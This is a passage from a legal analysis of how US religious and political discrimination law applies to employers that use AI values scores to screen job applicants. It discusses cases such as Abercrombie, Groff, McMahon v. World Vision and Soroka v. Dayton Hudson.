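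The jury was much less receptive to the firing claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Verdict Form* (2018) asked whether an employee's rejection of the practices had motivated her dismissal "at least in part". Eight employees made that claim and only one, Faith Pabon, won. This matters for values scores because a rejected applicant cannot bring a claim about the office atmosphere. She has to prove that the employer turned her away for not sharing its beliefs, the kind of claim that seven of the eight employees lost.

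### When a values statement becomes a creed

Most corporate values statements are very different from Onionhead. Scoring applicants for honesty or attention to customers does not involve beliefs about life, purpose and death, and an employee can meet the standard by behaving well at work. Jordan claimed divine authority, made people take part in rites and gave orders about their marriages. The programme counted as religious even though the company described it as a management tool, and a vendor's description of a rubric as "culture" would not prevent the same result.

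A practical check is whether an applicant could get the top score by describing only how she would behave at work, though courts have not adopted this as a rule. A criterion like "keeps promises to customers" passes, but "shares our higher purpose" might not, because a model could score spiritual language more highly even if the company never meant to ask for it.

Under present law, an applicant who loses points for failing to endorse anti-racism or free enterprise probably can't win by arguing that the employer's ideology is a religion, because the EEOC and the courts don't count political and social philosophies as religions, even when people hold them fervently. The applicant has a better claim if his own objection to the ideology is religious.

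The case is harder when an owner takes one belief from his religion, such as opposition to same-sex marriage, and scores applicants on whether they agree. The applicants could say that he is penalising them for not sharing his religion. The broad wording "all aspects" of belief supports them, but it is unsettled whether a single belief is enough. An ordinary company takes an even greater legal risk if it favours people because they share the owner's religion. In *Noyes v. Kelly Services* (2007), the Ninth Circuit let an employee go to trial on her claim that a manager had promoted a fellow member of his religious group over her. Churches and some other religious organisations have an exemption that lets them prefer members of their own religion.

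### Rubrics, inferences and proxies

Discrimination is easiest to prove when the rubric names religion. The EEOC's manual gives the examples of an employer that rejects an applicant for being an evangelical Christian and a supervisor who denies someone a promotion to favour a fellow Jew. Under a cut-off, a bonus for belief has the same effect as a penalty for lacking it. If the logistics company replaced one of its five values with "lives by Christian principles", an atheist who scored 14 on each of the other four and zero on that one would total 56 and miss the cut-off of 60. Title VII permits a religious requirement that is genuinely necessary to a particular job, but a parcel company could hardly show that.

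More often the rubric does not mention religion and the model infers it, perhaps from a photograph taken at a mosque. If the employer asked the model to guess applicants' religions and used the answers, the case is nearly as simple as one with a written rule. If the employer did not ask, but a manager rejects an applicant after reading model notes that describe her "religious commitments" as a concern, the notes are strong evidence of discrimination.

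The system's inference about a person's religion may also be wrong. Under the EEOC's manual, such a case depends on the discriminating official's motive rather than the victim's actual beliefs, so acting on a mistaken inference should still count as discrimination. But some trial courts have dismissed claims by people whose employers mistook them for members of a religion. A misidentified applicant to a private employer therefore has less secure protection than a public employee, who can rely on *Heffernan*.

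An employer can also discriminate intentionally through a proxy, such as weekend availability, a two-year gap for missionary service, or a degree from a religious college. The investigator needs to know why somebody chose the feature and whether the employer applies it evenly. At the logistics company, the investigator could compare the Sabbath observer with applicants who cannot work Saturdays because of childcare or football. If only the Sabbath observer loses points, the company is probably penalising religion. If they all lose points alike, the remaining complaint about the scoring rule is statistical, a kind of claim the federal government no longer favours.

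### Avoiding an accommodation, or refusing one

An employer that treats everyone alike can still violate Title VII, which requires employers to make exceptions for religious practice. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores* (2015), Samantha Elauf, a Muslim teenager, wore a headscarf to an interview at a clothing shop in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The assistant manager scored her 6 on the company's interview form, enough to be hired, but suspected that the scarf was religious and knew that the company's dress code banned caps. On a district manager's instruction, the assistant manager cut Elauf's appearance score from 2 to 1, which brought her total below the pass mark.

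Abercrombie argued that Elauf had never told it she needed an accommodation. The Supreme Court held that an applicant need only show that the employer's wish to avoid an accommodation was a motivating factor in the rejection. An unconfirmed suspicion that the applicant needs one can be enough. The Court gave the example of an employer who guesses that an applicant is an Orthodox Jew who will not work on Saturdays and rejects him for that reason.

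The logistics company's case is very close to that one, except that Abercrombie's managers suspected that Elauf's scarf was religious, whereas nobody at the logistics company read the applicant's essay. The Court noted that an employer might lack the necessary motive if it did not even suspect that a practice was religious, but it did not decide the point because the case did not raise it. The applicant can answer that she wrote the word "Sabbath" in a document the company had requested, and that a company should not escape the law by having software do its reading. That seems the better view, but neither she nor any employer should be sure of it.

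An employer can fail to accommodate a worker's religious practice even if it wasn't trying to avoid accommodating it. The law requires accommodation unless it would cause "undue hardship", and for decades courts let employers show this with anything "more than a de minimis cost". *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) involved Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who worked for the Postal Service and refused to deliver Amazon parcels on Sundays. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the de minimis standard, held that an employer must show a burden that is substantial in the overall context of its business, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test. The EEOC's regulation, as eCFR displayed it in July 2026, still contained the old standard, so a compliance officer who checks only the regulation will apply the wrong test.

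The logistics company could probably let her swap Saturdays for Sundays at a depot with eighty drivers, but it might be able to show undue hardship at one with three drivers and a contract for daily delivery. An employer may not simply assume that many others will ask for the same exception. The EEOC expects it to help find a substitute and to consider flexible schedules and transfers. The company did none of this, because it used the score to screen her out before anyone considered whether to accommodate her.

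The EEOC also describes a way to ask about availability. The employer states the normal hours, tells applicants they need not mention religious absences, and asks whether they are otherwise free to work. It raises accommodation only after offering the job. If an employer instead asks about availability before the offer without a business necessity, learns that a qualified applicant needs accommodation, and rejects them, the agency will infer discrimination and expect the employer to disprove it. The logistics company could follow this procedure by taking availability out of the score and asking about it at the end.

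Some applicants may object to the scoring technology itself. The EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015) reports the agency's win for an evangelical Christian miner whom two companies had forced to retire over his religious objection to biometric hand scanning. By the same reasoning, an applicant with a sincere religious objection to an AI interview could ask for a human interviewer, usually at little cost to the employer.

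### Intent when a model supplies the reason

Disparate treatment requires intent, but not hostility. Since 1991, Title VII has let a claimant win by proving that religion was a motivating factor, even if the employer also had other reasons. An employer that proves it would have rejected her anyway avoids damages, though a court can still order it to change its practice.

Where there is no direct evidence of discrimination, courts usually follow a sequence from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she was qualified and that the circumstances suggest discrimination, and the employer then gives a lawful reason. After that, as the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2017) explains, the central question is whether she has enough evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. An employer that relies on a values score may have little to offer as a reason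 except the number. Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the employer's explanation must be specific enough for the applicant to contest, and a score of 59, for example, explains little by itself.

A court will look for intent in the people who designed or used the tool, because it cannot examine a model for motive. The author of the rubric may have wanted to exclude a group, or a manager may have read a religious reason in the model's output and acted on it. Intent is less clear if managers learn that the tool gives Muslims lower scores and keep using it. Courts generally require that an employer act because of that effect, not merely with knowledge of it. Still, continuing after repeated warnings would be good evidence that the managers wanted the result.

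The hardest case is one in which the model deducted points for religion without anyone knowing. The applicant's best precedent is *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), in which a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead to protect unborn children. The Supreme Court held that a good motive does not make an openly discriminatory policy neutral. If the applicant can show that the same essay scores 70 without the word "Sabbath" and 59 with it, she can argue that the company ran a process that treated people differently by religion, whatever its managers intended.

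The employer would reply that Johnson Controls wrote down its policy and chose to follow it, whereas here nobody adopted any rule about religion, so a hidden tendency in the software would be an effect rather than a purpose. This argument is serious if the company tested the product and had no reason to suspect it, but much weaker if the company never checked. In the humanities grants case, McMahon reasoned that an agency is responsible for the labels it adopts. That reasoning would help the applicant, but it concerned the Constitution and does not bind a court applying Title VII.

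The model's written explanation may prove a manager's intent, because it shows what the manager saw. But the model may have written it after grading, without reporting what actually lowered the score.

### Belief or conduct

Employers will usually say that they rejected someone for conduct, or for lacking an attitude the job requires, and not for a belief, and sometimes they are right. In *Peterson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2004), an employee responded to the company's diversity posters by displaying Bible verses that condemned homosexuality. He admitted that he meant them to be hurtful, and refused to take them down unless the company removed its posters. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had fired him for his conduct and did not have to accommodate it. An employer could similarly mark down an applicant who had harassed customers online, even if the harassment included quotes from scripture.

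The argument is weaker when the applicant has done nothing and the score measures agreement. Suppose another of the logistics company's values is "celebrates what makes each colleague different". An applicant writes that his faith does not allow him to celebrate same-sex marriages, but that he will treat every colleague with courtesy. The model gives him 2 points for this value and 14 for each of the others, and he fails with a total of 58.

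A court considered nearly the same problem in *Buonanno v. AT&T Broadband* (2004). The company required employees to agree to "respect and value" one another's differences. Albert Buonanno, a Christian, promised not to discriminate against or harass anyone but would not sign a promise to value behaviour he thought sinful, and the company fired him. A federal judge in Colorado ruled that it had failed to accommodate him. The company could have discussed what the words meant and accepted his promise about how he would behave.

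The logistics company could do the same at almost no cost by rewriting the value as "treats every colleague with respect", so it would struggle to show undue hardship. It can fairly argue that a warehouse crew has to work together and that contempt for colleagues drives people out. But the applicant promised to treat colleagues with respect, and lost his points for declining to profess something more. A patriotic employer would face the same difficulty if it scored "pride in the flag" and rejected a Jehovah's Witness who does not salute it. An applicant who wrote only that diversity programmes waste money would have no claim under Title VII's religion provisions.

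### What the EEOC is pursuing

Religious bias has been one of the EEOC's declared priorities since January 2025. The agency's new lawsuits over religious bias rose by about 50% in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Law360's *EEOC Making Good On Promise To Combat Religious Bias*. Littler (2026) counts about 97 EEOC suits on substantive issues in total, similar to the year before, so religion has taken a larger share of a small caseload.

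Many recent cases involve schedules and vaccines. In September 2026 the EEOC settled with Blue Eagle Contracting, a mail-delivery company in California that had not given a truck driver Sundays off for church. *EEOC pursues more claims of workplace religious discrimination* (Brumley, 2026) describes the case as part of an aggressive campaign on behalf of Christians. Northwestern Medicine agreed in May to pay $325,000 over refused vaccine exemptions (EEOC, 2026). According to the EEOC, Marriott's timeshare companies agreed in December 2025 to pay $175,000 to settle a religious discrimination suit, and Columbia University has established a $21 million fund for a class of claimants.

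None of these announcements concerns a values score, but Blue Eagle is close to the running example. Both companies deliver every day of the week, and each dealt with someone who would not work on a holy day. The Blue Eagle driver knew that his employer had refused his request, but the logistics company's applicant knows only that she did not get the job. She normally has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law.

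## Organisations that may lawfully choose people by belief

A church could openly reject the same Sabbath observer for belonging to the wrong faith, and she would have no claim under Title VII, because Congress exempted religious organisations from the ban on religious discrimination. The First Amendment gives them still more freedom in choosing clergy and people with similar duties. Other employers can defend a religious test only by proving that the job requires it. Secular groups with a message also have a constitutional right to choose the people who will carry it, but this right is of little use to an ordinary business.

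### The exemption for religious organisations

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–1. Exemption*, Title VII does not apply to a religious corporation, association, educational institution or society when it employs people "of a particular religion" for work connected with its activities. The 1964 version covered only religious activities, but Congress deleted the word "religious" in 1972, so the exemption now extends to every job, including cleaning and accounting. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Corporation of the Presiding Bishop v. Amos* (1987), in which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had dismissed a building engineer from a gymnasium it ran because he did not qualify for the certificate that admits members to its temples.

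A separate provision in the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* lets schools and colleges hire by religion if a religion substantially owns, supports, controls or manages them, or if their curriculum aims to propagate a religion. A religious history alone does not qualify a school. In *EEOC v. Kamehameha Schools* (1993), the Ninth Circuit found that the schools were mainly secular and held that they could not hire only Protestant teachers, even though their founder's will required it.

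Title VII does not define a religious organisation. According to Taft's *EEOC Updates Guidance on Protections for Religious Employers*, the agency's 2021 manual lists nine factors for deciding whether an employer is one. It is less clear whether a for-profit company can qualify. Phelps Dunbar's *What Employers Need to Know About the Long-Awaited EEOC Religious Discrimination Update* (2020) reports that the draft manual did not rule this out. Courts have been less willing to exempt such companies. In *EEOC v. Townley Engineering* (1988), the Ninth Circuit refused the exemption to a mining equipment maker whose owners held weekly devotional services and put Bible verses on its commercial documents.

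Church Law & Tax's *Application to Religious Organizations* states the usual view that the exemption lifts only the ban on religious discrimination and leaves in place the bans on discrimination by race, colour, sex and national origin. A faith score could violate those bans without anyone at the church noticing, for example if a model treated the vocabulary of mostly white congregations as a sign of sound belief.

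### Membership or conduct

Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends beyond preferring fellow believers. Suppose a Baptist charity rejects a Baptist accountant because she is married to a woman. The Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that sex discrimination includes discrimination by sexual orientation, and on the narrow reading the exemption does not excuse the charity's decision. On the broad reading, the charity may require its staff to live by its teaching as well as profess it.

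The statute's wording favours the broad reading. Title VII defines religion to include practice, and the exemption covers all of Title VII, not just the ban on religious discrimination. The US Catholic bishops' conference made the second point when the EEOC drafted its manual, objecting that the narrow reading had "no textual basis" (USCCB (2020)). Texas (2026) argued for the broad reading in a Fifth Circuit case about protections for pregnant workers. ECFA's *Victory for World Vision, Hiring Questions Remain* adds an argument from *Bostock*, where the Court mentioned the exemption as a protection for religious employers. The exemption would give them little protection if it never applied to the claims *Bostock* created.

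But the broad reading could excuse a great deal. In *EEOC v. Fremont Christian School* (1986), a school gave health insurance to married men but not to married women, because it believed the husband is the head of the household. The Ninth Circuit held this unlawful. Under the broad reading, the school would have a good argument that it had acted on religion. The text seems to favour the bishops, but a compliance officer shouldn't rely on that while older appeals decisions like *Fremont* remain good law.

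If a values score adds points for doctrine to points for conduct, it can hide which one decided the case, so a religious employer should keep the two separate. The employer also needs to apply its conduct rules evenly. If it marks down unmarried women who are pregnant but never asks about men who have fathered children outside marriage, it will struggle to defend its decisions under either reading of the religious exemption.

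### The ministerial exception

A religious employer doesn't need the statute for some jobs. In *Hosanna-Tabor Evangelical Lutheran Church and School v. EEOC* (2012), a Lutheran school dismissed Cheryl Perich, a teacher who had been ill with narcolepsy and had threatened to sue. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment barred her disability claim because she was a minister. She had a religious title and training, taught religion four days a week and led prayers. *Our Lady of Guadalupe School v. Morrissey-Berru* (2020) extended the rule to two Catholic-school teachers with much less religious training and no clerical title. The Court said that what an employee does matters most.

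The ministerial exception covers only religious organisations, and only jobs with vital religious duties. For those jobs it bars every kind of employment discrimination claim, including those based on race, age and disability, and the employer need not give a religious reason. If a church chose its pastor with a model that scored women lower, a rejected woman could not get a court to review the choice under employment law.

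The leading recent decision is *McMahon v. World Vision Inc* (Tallman, 2025). Aubry McMahon applied to a Christian charity for a remote customer-service job paying $13 to $15 an hour. A recruiter asked whether she could comply with the charity's standards of conduct, which confine sex to marriage between a man and a woman, and she replied, "I'm aligned, yes!" The charity offered her the job, learned that she had a wife, and withdrew the offer three days later. The trial judge first ruled for the charity, then reversed himself and entered a $120,000 judgment for McMahon.

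The Ninth Circuit ruled for World Vision in August 2025. The charity's representatives explain its mission to donors and pray with them, and it regards fundraising as ministry. The court held that it did not matter that most of the work was secular. *McMahon v. World Vision*, a page by the charity's lawyers at Becket, lists no later ruling.

Tallman also said that secretaries, accountants and custodians at World Vision would not count as ministers, although they too must attend chapel and bear witness to Christ. Requiring all staff to live by the organisation's religious values is not enough to make them ministers, so an employer cannot achieve this by giving everyone a faith score. The employer has the burden of proof and therefore needs a record of each job's religious duties. The court found that the marriage rule discriminated by sex on its face, but it did not decide whether Title VII's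 exemption would have excused it.

### The Yakima case

State law can be stricter than Title VII. Washington's discrimination statute exempts religious nonprofits, but in 2021 the state's supreme court limited the exemption to ministers. The Union Gospel Mission of Yakima, which runs a homeless shelter, requires all of its roughly 150 employees to share its beliefs and follow its rule on marriage, and it screens out applicants who express disagreement. It sued before the state had taken any action against it, citing two jobs it wanted to fill, an IT technician and an operations assistant.

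In January 2026 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel ruled for the mission in *Union Gospel Mission of Yakima Washington v. Brown* (Bumatay, 2026). The panel reasoned that the ministerial exception is one part of a wider doctrine of church autonomy. That doctrine also allows a religious ministry to hire only fellow believers for non-ministerial jobs, if the decision rests on a sincere religious belief. The ministry may not discriminate on any other ground, and the panel did not consider hospitals or businesses that a church runs.

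Nobody can rely on that opinion now, because in June the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the ruling. Chief Judge Murguia wrote the order (2026), and Bumatay dissented from it because he thought a ruling for the state was "likely a foregone conclusion". Eleven judges heard the case on 29 September, and the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) showed no decision by 1 November.

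The mission's best argument is that its staff form a religious community whatever their jobs. Its lawyers say in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Union Gospel Mission of Yakima v. Brown* (2026) that everyone "from the CEO to the cook" prays together, and that no federal appeals court has forced a religious group to hire people who can't live out its beliefs. According to Dailyfly's *Court Fight Pits Religious Group That Doesn’t Want LGBTQ+ Employees*, the state's lawyer said at the 2025 hearing that the mission wants to discriminate "in hiring for any position". The court may avoid choosing between these arguments. Law360's *Ministry's Stance In Anti-LGBTQ Hiring Suit Confuses 9th Circ* reports that several judges suggested in September that the mission was already safe because the state had accepted that the jobs were ministerial. The mission's own lawyer had conceded in 2025 that the jobs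 were not ministerial.

### Jobs that require a religion

Any employer may choose workers by religion where religion is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that business. The defence also covers sex and national origin, but never race. A federal court in Texas accepted it in *Kern v. Dynalectron* (1983) for helicopter pilots who had to fly into Mecca, where a non-Muslim pilot risked execution. A Christian bookshop probably could not use the defence for cashiers, because people of any religion or none can do that job.

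Even where the defence applies, it does not justify ranking people by devotion. The pilots had to be Muslim, but being more devout did not make a pilot better qualified to fly.

### Secular groups with a message

Title VII does not protect ordinary political opinion, so most campaigning groups need no exemption to hire people who agree with them. They need a defence when a state law protects the opinion, or when an applicant disagrees for religious reasons. The First Amendment right of expressive association may provide that defence.

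In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Scouts had expelled James Dale, an assistant scoutmaster, after a newspaper identified him as a gay-rights activist. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that New Jersey could not make them take him back, because his presence would significantly burden their message about homosexuality. *Slattery v. Hochul* (2023) applied this right to exclude people to paid staff. A New York law forbade employers to penalise workers for their reproductive decisions, and the Second Circuit revived a claim by an organisation running anti-abortion pregnancy centres, which objected that it would have to employ people who had acted against its cause. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), the same court held that the right depends on the particular job, so such an organisation has a stronger case for excluding a counsellor than a bookkeeper.

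An ordinary company is very unlikely to succeed in claiming a right of expressive association. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected a law firm's argument that freedom of association let it refuse to consider women as partners. The logistics company exists to deliver parcels. If publishing a values statement made it an expressive association, any employer could avoid Title VII by writing one.

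Religious business owners have done better with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits federal burdens on religious practice. In *Braidwood Management v. EEOC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that the Act protected a Christian-owned company from EEOC enforcement over its rules on sexuality and gender. *Christian Employers Can Now Discriminate Against Trans People* (Covert, 2026) reports that a recent settlement also bars the agency from investigating members of the Christian Employers Alliance for gender-identity discrimination. The ruling and the settlement limit the EEOC but do not entitle a business to prefer Christians, and the settlement should not stop a rejected applicant from suing.

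### Is a score protected opinion?

A vendor may argue that its score is an opinion protected by the First Amendment, and courts have accepted this argument for published ratings. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), the Tenth Circuit protected Moody's negative view of the district's bonds, and in *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's page rankings as opinion. A vendor that published a table ranking politicians by fidelity to Catholic teaching would have a strong First Amendment defence.

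Selling scores to employers is different, because discrimination law regulates hiring decisions. In the closest precedent, *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court let the city forbid a newspaper from arranging job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The newspaper was not the employer, but it was helping employers make an illegal choice. A vendor that sorts applicants by faith for a secular employer does much the same. Confidential reports also receive less protection than public debate. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Court allowed damages more readily for a false credit report sent to five subscribers than for speech on a public issue.

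### One scorer, two customers

Suppose a vendor sells a model that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 for agreement with an evangelical statement of faith. One customer is a school that a church owns and runs, and the other is a hardware shop whose owner belongs to that church. Each has 40 employees, and state law matches Title VII.

| Use of the score | Church school | Hardware shop |
|---|---|---|
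| Reject a cleaner for belonging to another faith | Lawful under the exemption | Unlawful |
| Reject a cleaner of the same faith because she is married to a woman | Disputed | Unlawful |
| Set a lower pass mark for church members | Lawful under the exemption | Unlawful |
| Advertise for Christians only | Lawful under the exemption | Unlawful, unless the job requires it |
| Choose a religion teacher | No discrimination claim, whatever the reason | No such job |

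The shop should stop using this scorer. Giving faith a small weight would not solve its legal problem, because a decision can be unlawful even if religion was only one motivating factor.

The school should write its own rubric instead of using the vendor's definition of evangelical belief. If the model deducts points for an applicant's views on immigration, and the church's teaching doesn't address immigration, the school will struggle to show that it chose by religion. If the school were in Washington, it would also have to wait for the Yakima ruling before it could be confident that scoring cleaners on their beliefs is lawful.

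The vendor's main risk comes from working for the shop, because applicants the shop rejects may sue the vendor as the shop's agent. If the vendor also finds candidates, it may count as an employment agency, which the U.S. Code forbids to "classify" people by religion. The exemption for religious organisations doesn't mention employment agencies, though the defence for genuine job requirements does, so the vendor would have to argue that it shares the school's exemption when it works for the school. That argument seems reasonable, but the statute doesn't settle it.

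A vendor that sells to both the school and the shop will find it harder to plead ignorance, because it knows that it built a religious test and that the shop is not a religious organisation. It could require proof of religious status before switching the feature on. It should also keep the customers' data separate. If a teacher applies to the school and later to the shop, a shared profile could show her faith score to a shop manager who has no lawful use for it.

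## Screening by political opinion in private business

The hardware shop has to stop scoring applicants for their faith, but in much of the United States it could lawfully score them for their politics. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Was it something I said?*, private employment without a union contract is "at will" by default in every state except Montana, so an employer can dismiss someone for a bad reason or for none. Neither Title VII nor the First Amendment protects ordinary political opinion against a private employer, so any protection comes almost entirely from state and local law.

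Workplace Fairness says in *Retaliation* that most private employees have no legal protection against political discrimination. The law professor Eugene Volokh catalogued the statutes in *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity* (2012) and found that about half of Americans live in places that protect some private employees' speech or political activity. Both statements can be right, because many of the laws cover one narrow activity, such as signing a petition, and some protect only people who already have the job. Coverage has not changed much since 2012. In *Should the Law Limit Private-Employer-Imposed Speech Restrictions?*, Volokh (2022) added Utah and a number of cities and counties, and Volokh and Bambauer (2025) still put the total at roughly half the states.

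The Civil Rights Act of 1871 may provide one federal claim. It lets a person sue when two or more people conspire to injure him for supporting a candidate for president or Congress, and Volokh argues that two managers who agree to fire an employee for that reason are conspirators. The Eighth Circuit has rejected this argument twice, and several other appeals courts hold that employees of one company generally cannot conspire with each other. An employer and an outside vendor are separate companies, so an agreement between them to give lower scores to one candidate's supporters might avoid that rule. A rejected applicant would still have to persuade a court that not being hired is an injury the Act covers.

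### Party, activity and belief

The District of Columbia bans discrimination based on party affiliation. The D.C. Council's *Definitions* describe this affiliation as "the state of belonging to or endorsing any political party" and count job applicants as employees. The ban also covers perceived affiliation, so an applicant wrongly labelled a Republican by a model could still bring a claim.

But this protection covers party affiliation, not individual political opinions. ArentFox Schiff's *Even the DCHRA Has Its Limits* describes a suit by a university employee named McCaskill, in which the court held that her political stance on gay marriage was not a political affiliation. A values score in Washington, D.C. can therefore penalise nearly any opinion that is common in a party, as long as it doesn't penalise affiliation with the party itself. An applicant could argue that the employer chose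 those opinions as a proxy for party affiliation, but she would need evidence of that purpose.

California's *Labor Code section 1101* (1937), as published by Public.Law, forbids employers to adopt any "rule, regulation, or policy" that tends to control or direct employees' political activities or affiliations. *California § 1102* (1937), as published by Counsel Stack, forbids employers to influence employees' political activity by threatening their jobs. Both sections mention only employees, but in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) the California Supreme Court held that they protect applicants as well. The court also interpreted political activity to include supporting a cause, not just a candidate.

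Some claimants have struggled to prove that the employer had a "policy." The same court defined the word in 1946 as a settled course that the employer follows, and a federal judge in California held in 2010 that a single act of retaliation was not enough. A values score makes a policy much easier to prove, because a rubric that software applies to every applicant is a settled course. The case is harder if the rubric does not mention politics but the model deducts points for political posts anyway. The employer would say it never adopted a political policy. The applicant would answer that its policy was to reject anyone the model scored below 60. She has a reasonable argument, since Volokh notes that an accepted course of conduct can be a policy even if nobody published it. It is less clear that California protects an opinion she has never acted on, such as one that a model infers from the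 tone of her essay.

New York protects a shorter list of activities. Under the New York State Senate's *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities* (2023), an employer or employment agency may not refuse to hire someone for running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or helping to raise funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. The activity must be legal and take place outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without its equipment. The list does not include holding a political opinion. The statute separately protects "recreational activities", and courts have disagreed about how much political activity that covers. One court treated an argument about politics at a social function as recreation, but another held that picketing is protest, not leisure.

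A 2023 amendment also protects people who refuse to attend an employer's meeting or view its communications when the main purpose is to convey the employer's opinion on political or religious matters. If the logistics company required applicants to watch a film about its position on immigration before writing their essays, rejecting those who declined would probably violate the amended law.

Only a few places protect political belief itself. Seattle's ordinance, as Volokh quotes it, covers any idea or belief about the purpose, conduct or organisation of government, whether or not a political party holds it, and related conduct that does not interfere with the job. Laws like this fit a values score best because the applicant doesn't have to show that she acted on her beliefs.

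| Place | What the law protects | Applicants? | Opinion without activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | Belonging to or endorsing a party | Yes | Only party allegiance, real or perceived |
| California | Political activities and affiliations, including support for a cause | Yes | Probably not |
| New York | Off-duty candidacy, campaigning and political fund-raising | Yes | No |
| Seattle | Political ideology and related conduct | Yes | Yes |
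| Connecticut | Exercise of First Amendment rights | No, only discipline and dismissal | Unclear |

A rejected job applicant has almost no chance of winning a claim under Connecticut's law. Its wording seems the broadest of the five, but courts there have refused to apply it even to denied promotions.

### What employers can say in reply

Employers' practical objection to protecting employees' political speech is that it can cost them money. Volokh gives the example of an employee who is paid $50,000, brings in $70,000 of value, and then says something that costs the firm $30,000 in lost sales and morale. He replies that laws against race and sex discrimination already make employers bear losses caused by other people's prejudices. In 2012 he was unsure that protecting employees' political speech was a good idea. Ten years later he was more inclined to support it, though he said he could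 not confidently say how often employers discriminate this way or how much speech it deters.

State statutes differ on whether an employer may fire someone whose politics hurt the business. New York excuses an employer when the activity creates a material conflict with its business interests, and an appeals court there let the German National Tourist Office fire an employee who had become known for translating Holocaust revisionist articles. Louisiana's statute has no such exception. A court there accepted that an employee's politics might drive away business and still held that the employer could not fire him.

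Some employers also have a constitutional defence. In *Nelson v. McClatchy Newspapers* (1997), the Washington Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a newspaper could bar its reporters from political activity, despite a state law protecting such activity, because the paper's credibility was part of what it published. Volokh thinks this reasoning should extend to actors, columnists and spokespeople, who speak for the employer. He thinks it should not extend to the great majority of workers, such as engineers, accountants and janitors, a group that clearly includes parcel drivers.

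### Soroka and the Target test

In 1991, a California court considered a test much like a values score. The retail chain Target required applicants for store security officer jobs to answer 704 true-or-false questions. Reardon (1991) quotes many of them in *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation*, including "I believe in the second coming of Christ" and "I am very strongly attracted by members of my own sex". An outside firm of psychologists scored the answers and, without showing them to Target, gave it ratings of each applicant on five traits and a recommendation on whether to hire.

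One of the five traits was "socialization", which Target defined as how far a person "subscribes to traditional values and mores" and feels obliged to follow them. Target had never formally validated the test, although it had tried the test on 17 or 18 of its better officers. The applicants' side suggested that the test turned away more than six in ten qualified people, which Target's experts disputed. Sibi Soroka, who led the class action, had got the job, but two other named plaintiffs, one of them a Mormon, had not.

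The trial judge refused to stop the test while the case went on, but the appeals court reversed. Reardon gave three reasons, each of which would matter to an applicant screened by a model today. First, California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as government, and he held that Target needed a compelling interest and a clear link between the questions and the job. Target had shown neither for its questions about religion or sexual orientation. Second, the religious questions violated the state's employment discrimination statute unless Target could prove they were job-related. Third, the court treated the struggle for gay rights as political activity and held that the test violated sections 1101 and 1102 by putting pressure on applicants. The court ruled this way even though Target never saw the individual answers, so an employer that receives only a total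 from its vendor would have the same difficulty.

Relying on the case is risky, however. The California Supreme Court granted review, which under the rules of the time removed the opinion from the citable reports. According to a note reproduced by Justia, the court dismissed the review as moot in November 1993, after the parties had settled. California Courts' *Unpublished/Non-Citable Opinions* gives the general rule that other courts and parties may not rely on such opinions. The privacy reasoning is also weaker since *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes, in which the California Supreme Court held that private organisations do not always need a compelling interest to justify an intrusion. These problems do not affect the ruling that sections 1101 and 1102 protect applicants, because it comes from the 1979 decision.

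The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported an estimated settlement of $2 million, while Multinational Monitor's *Names in the News* (1993) reported $1.3 million, for about 2,500 applicants, each of whom could expect at least $500. Target also had to destroy the test results. It denied that the settlement set any precedent, which was true in the strict legal sense.

### One post in three states

Suppose one of the logistics company's values is "represents us well in public". An applicant earns 14 points on each of the other four values, but the model gives her only 3 on this one because of a single post. Her total is 59, so she is rejected. Whether she has a legal claim depends on the post and the state. Texas is the comparison because it is not on Volokh's list of states that protect private employees' political activity.

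| The post | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges people to vote for her party's candidate for governor | Unlawful to penalise | Unlawful to penalise, if she posted it off duty | Lawful to penalise |
| Supports rent control | Unlawful to penalise, as support for a cause | Probably lawful to penalise | Lawful to penalise |
| Opposes abortion because her church teaches that life is sacred | Unlawful under state law and Title VII | Unlawful under Title VII | Unlawful under Title VII |

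These answers assume that she can prove she lost the points because of the post. The line New York draws is also arbitrary. The statute would have protected the second post if it had asked for donations to a tenants' lobbying group, because that would have been fund-raising for a political advocacy group. If the post had only praised her party without mentioning a candidate, she would have to argue that posting is a form of recreation. In Washington, D.C., by contrast, the law protects praise for the party but not the post about rent control.

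Federal law protects only the third post, and an atheist in Texas who posted the same opinion on philosophical grounds would usually have no claim. Volokh sees this difference as an argument for protecting speech generally, since judges would no longer have to decide how religious a moral conviction is. For a company that hires in all three states, the simplest solution is to exclude political posts from the model's input rather than build in three sets of rules.

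### Banks and "social credit scores"

Customers are in much the same position as applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by religion but does not mention politics. Some local laws offer partial protection. The District of Columbia's ban on political discrimination covers public accommodations, which the D.C. Council defines to include banks, insurers and credit information bureaus. A Washington bank therefore may not turn someone away for belonging to a party.

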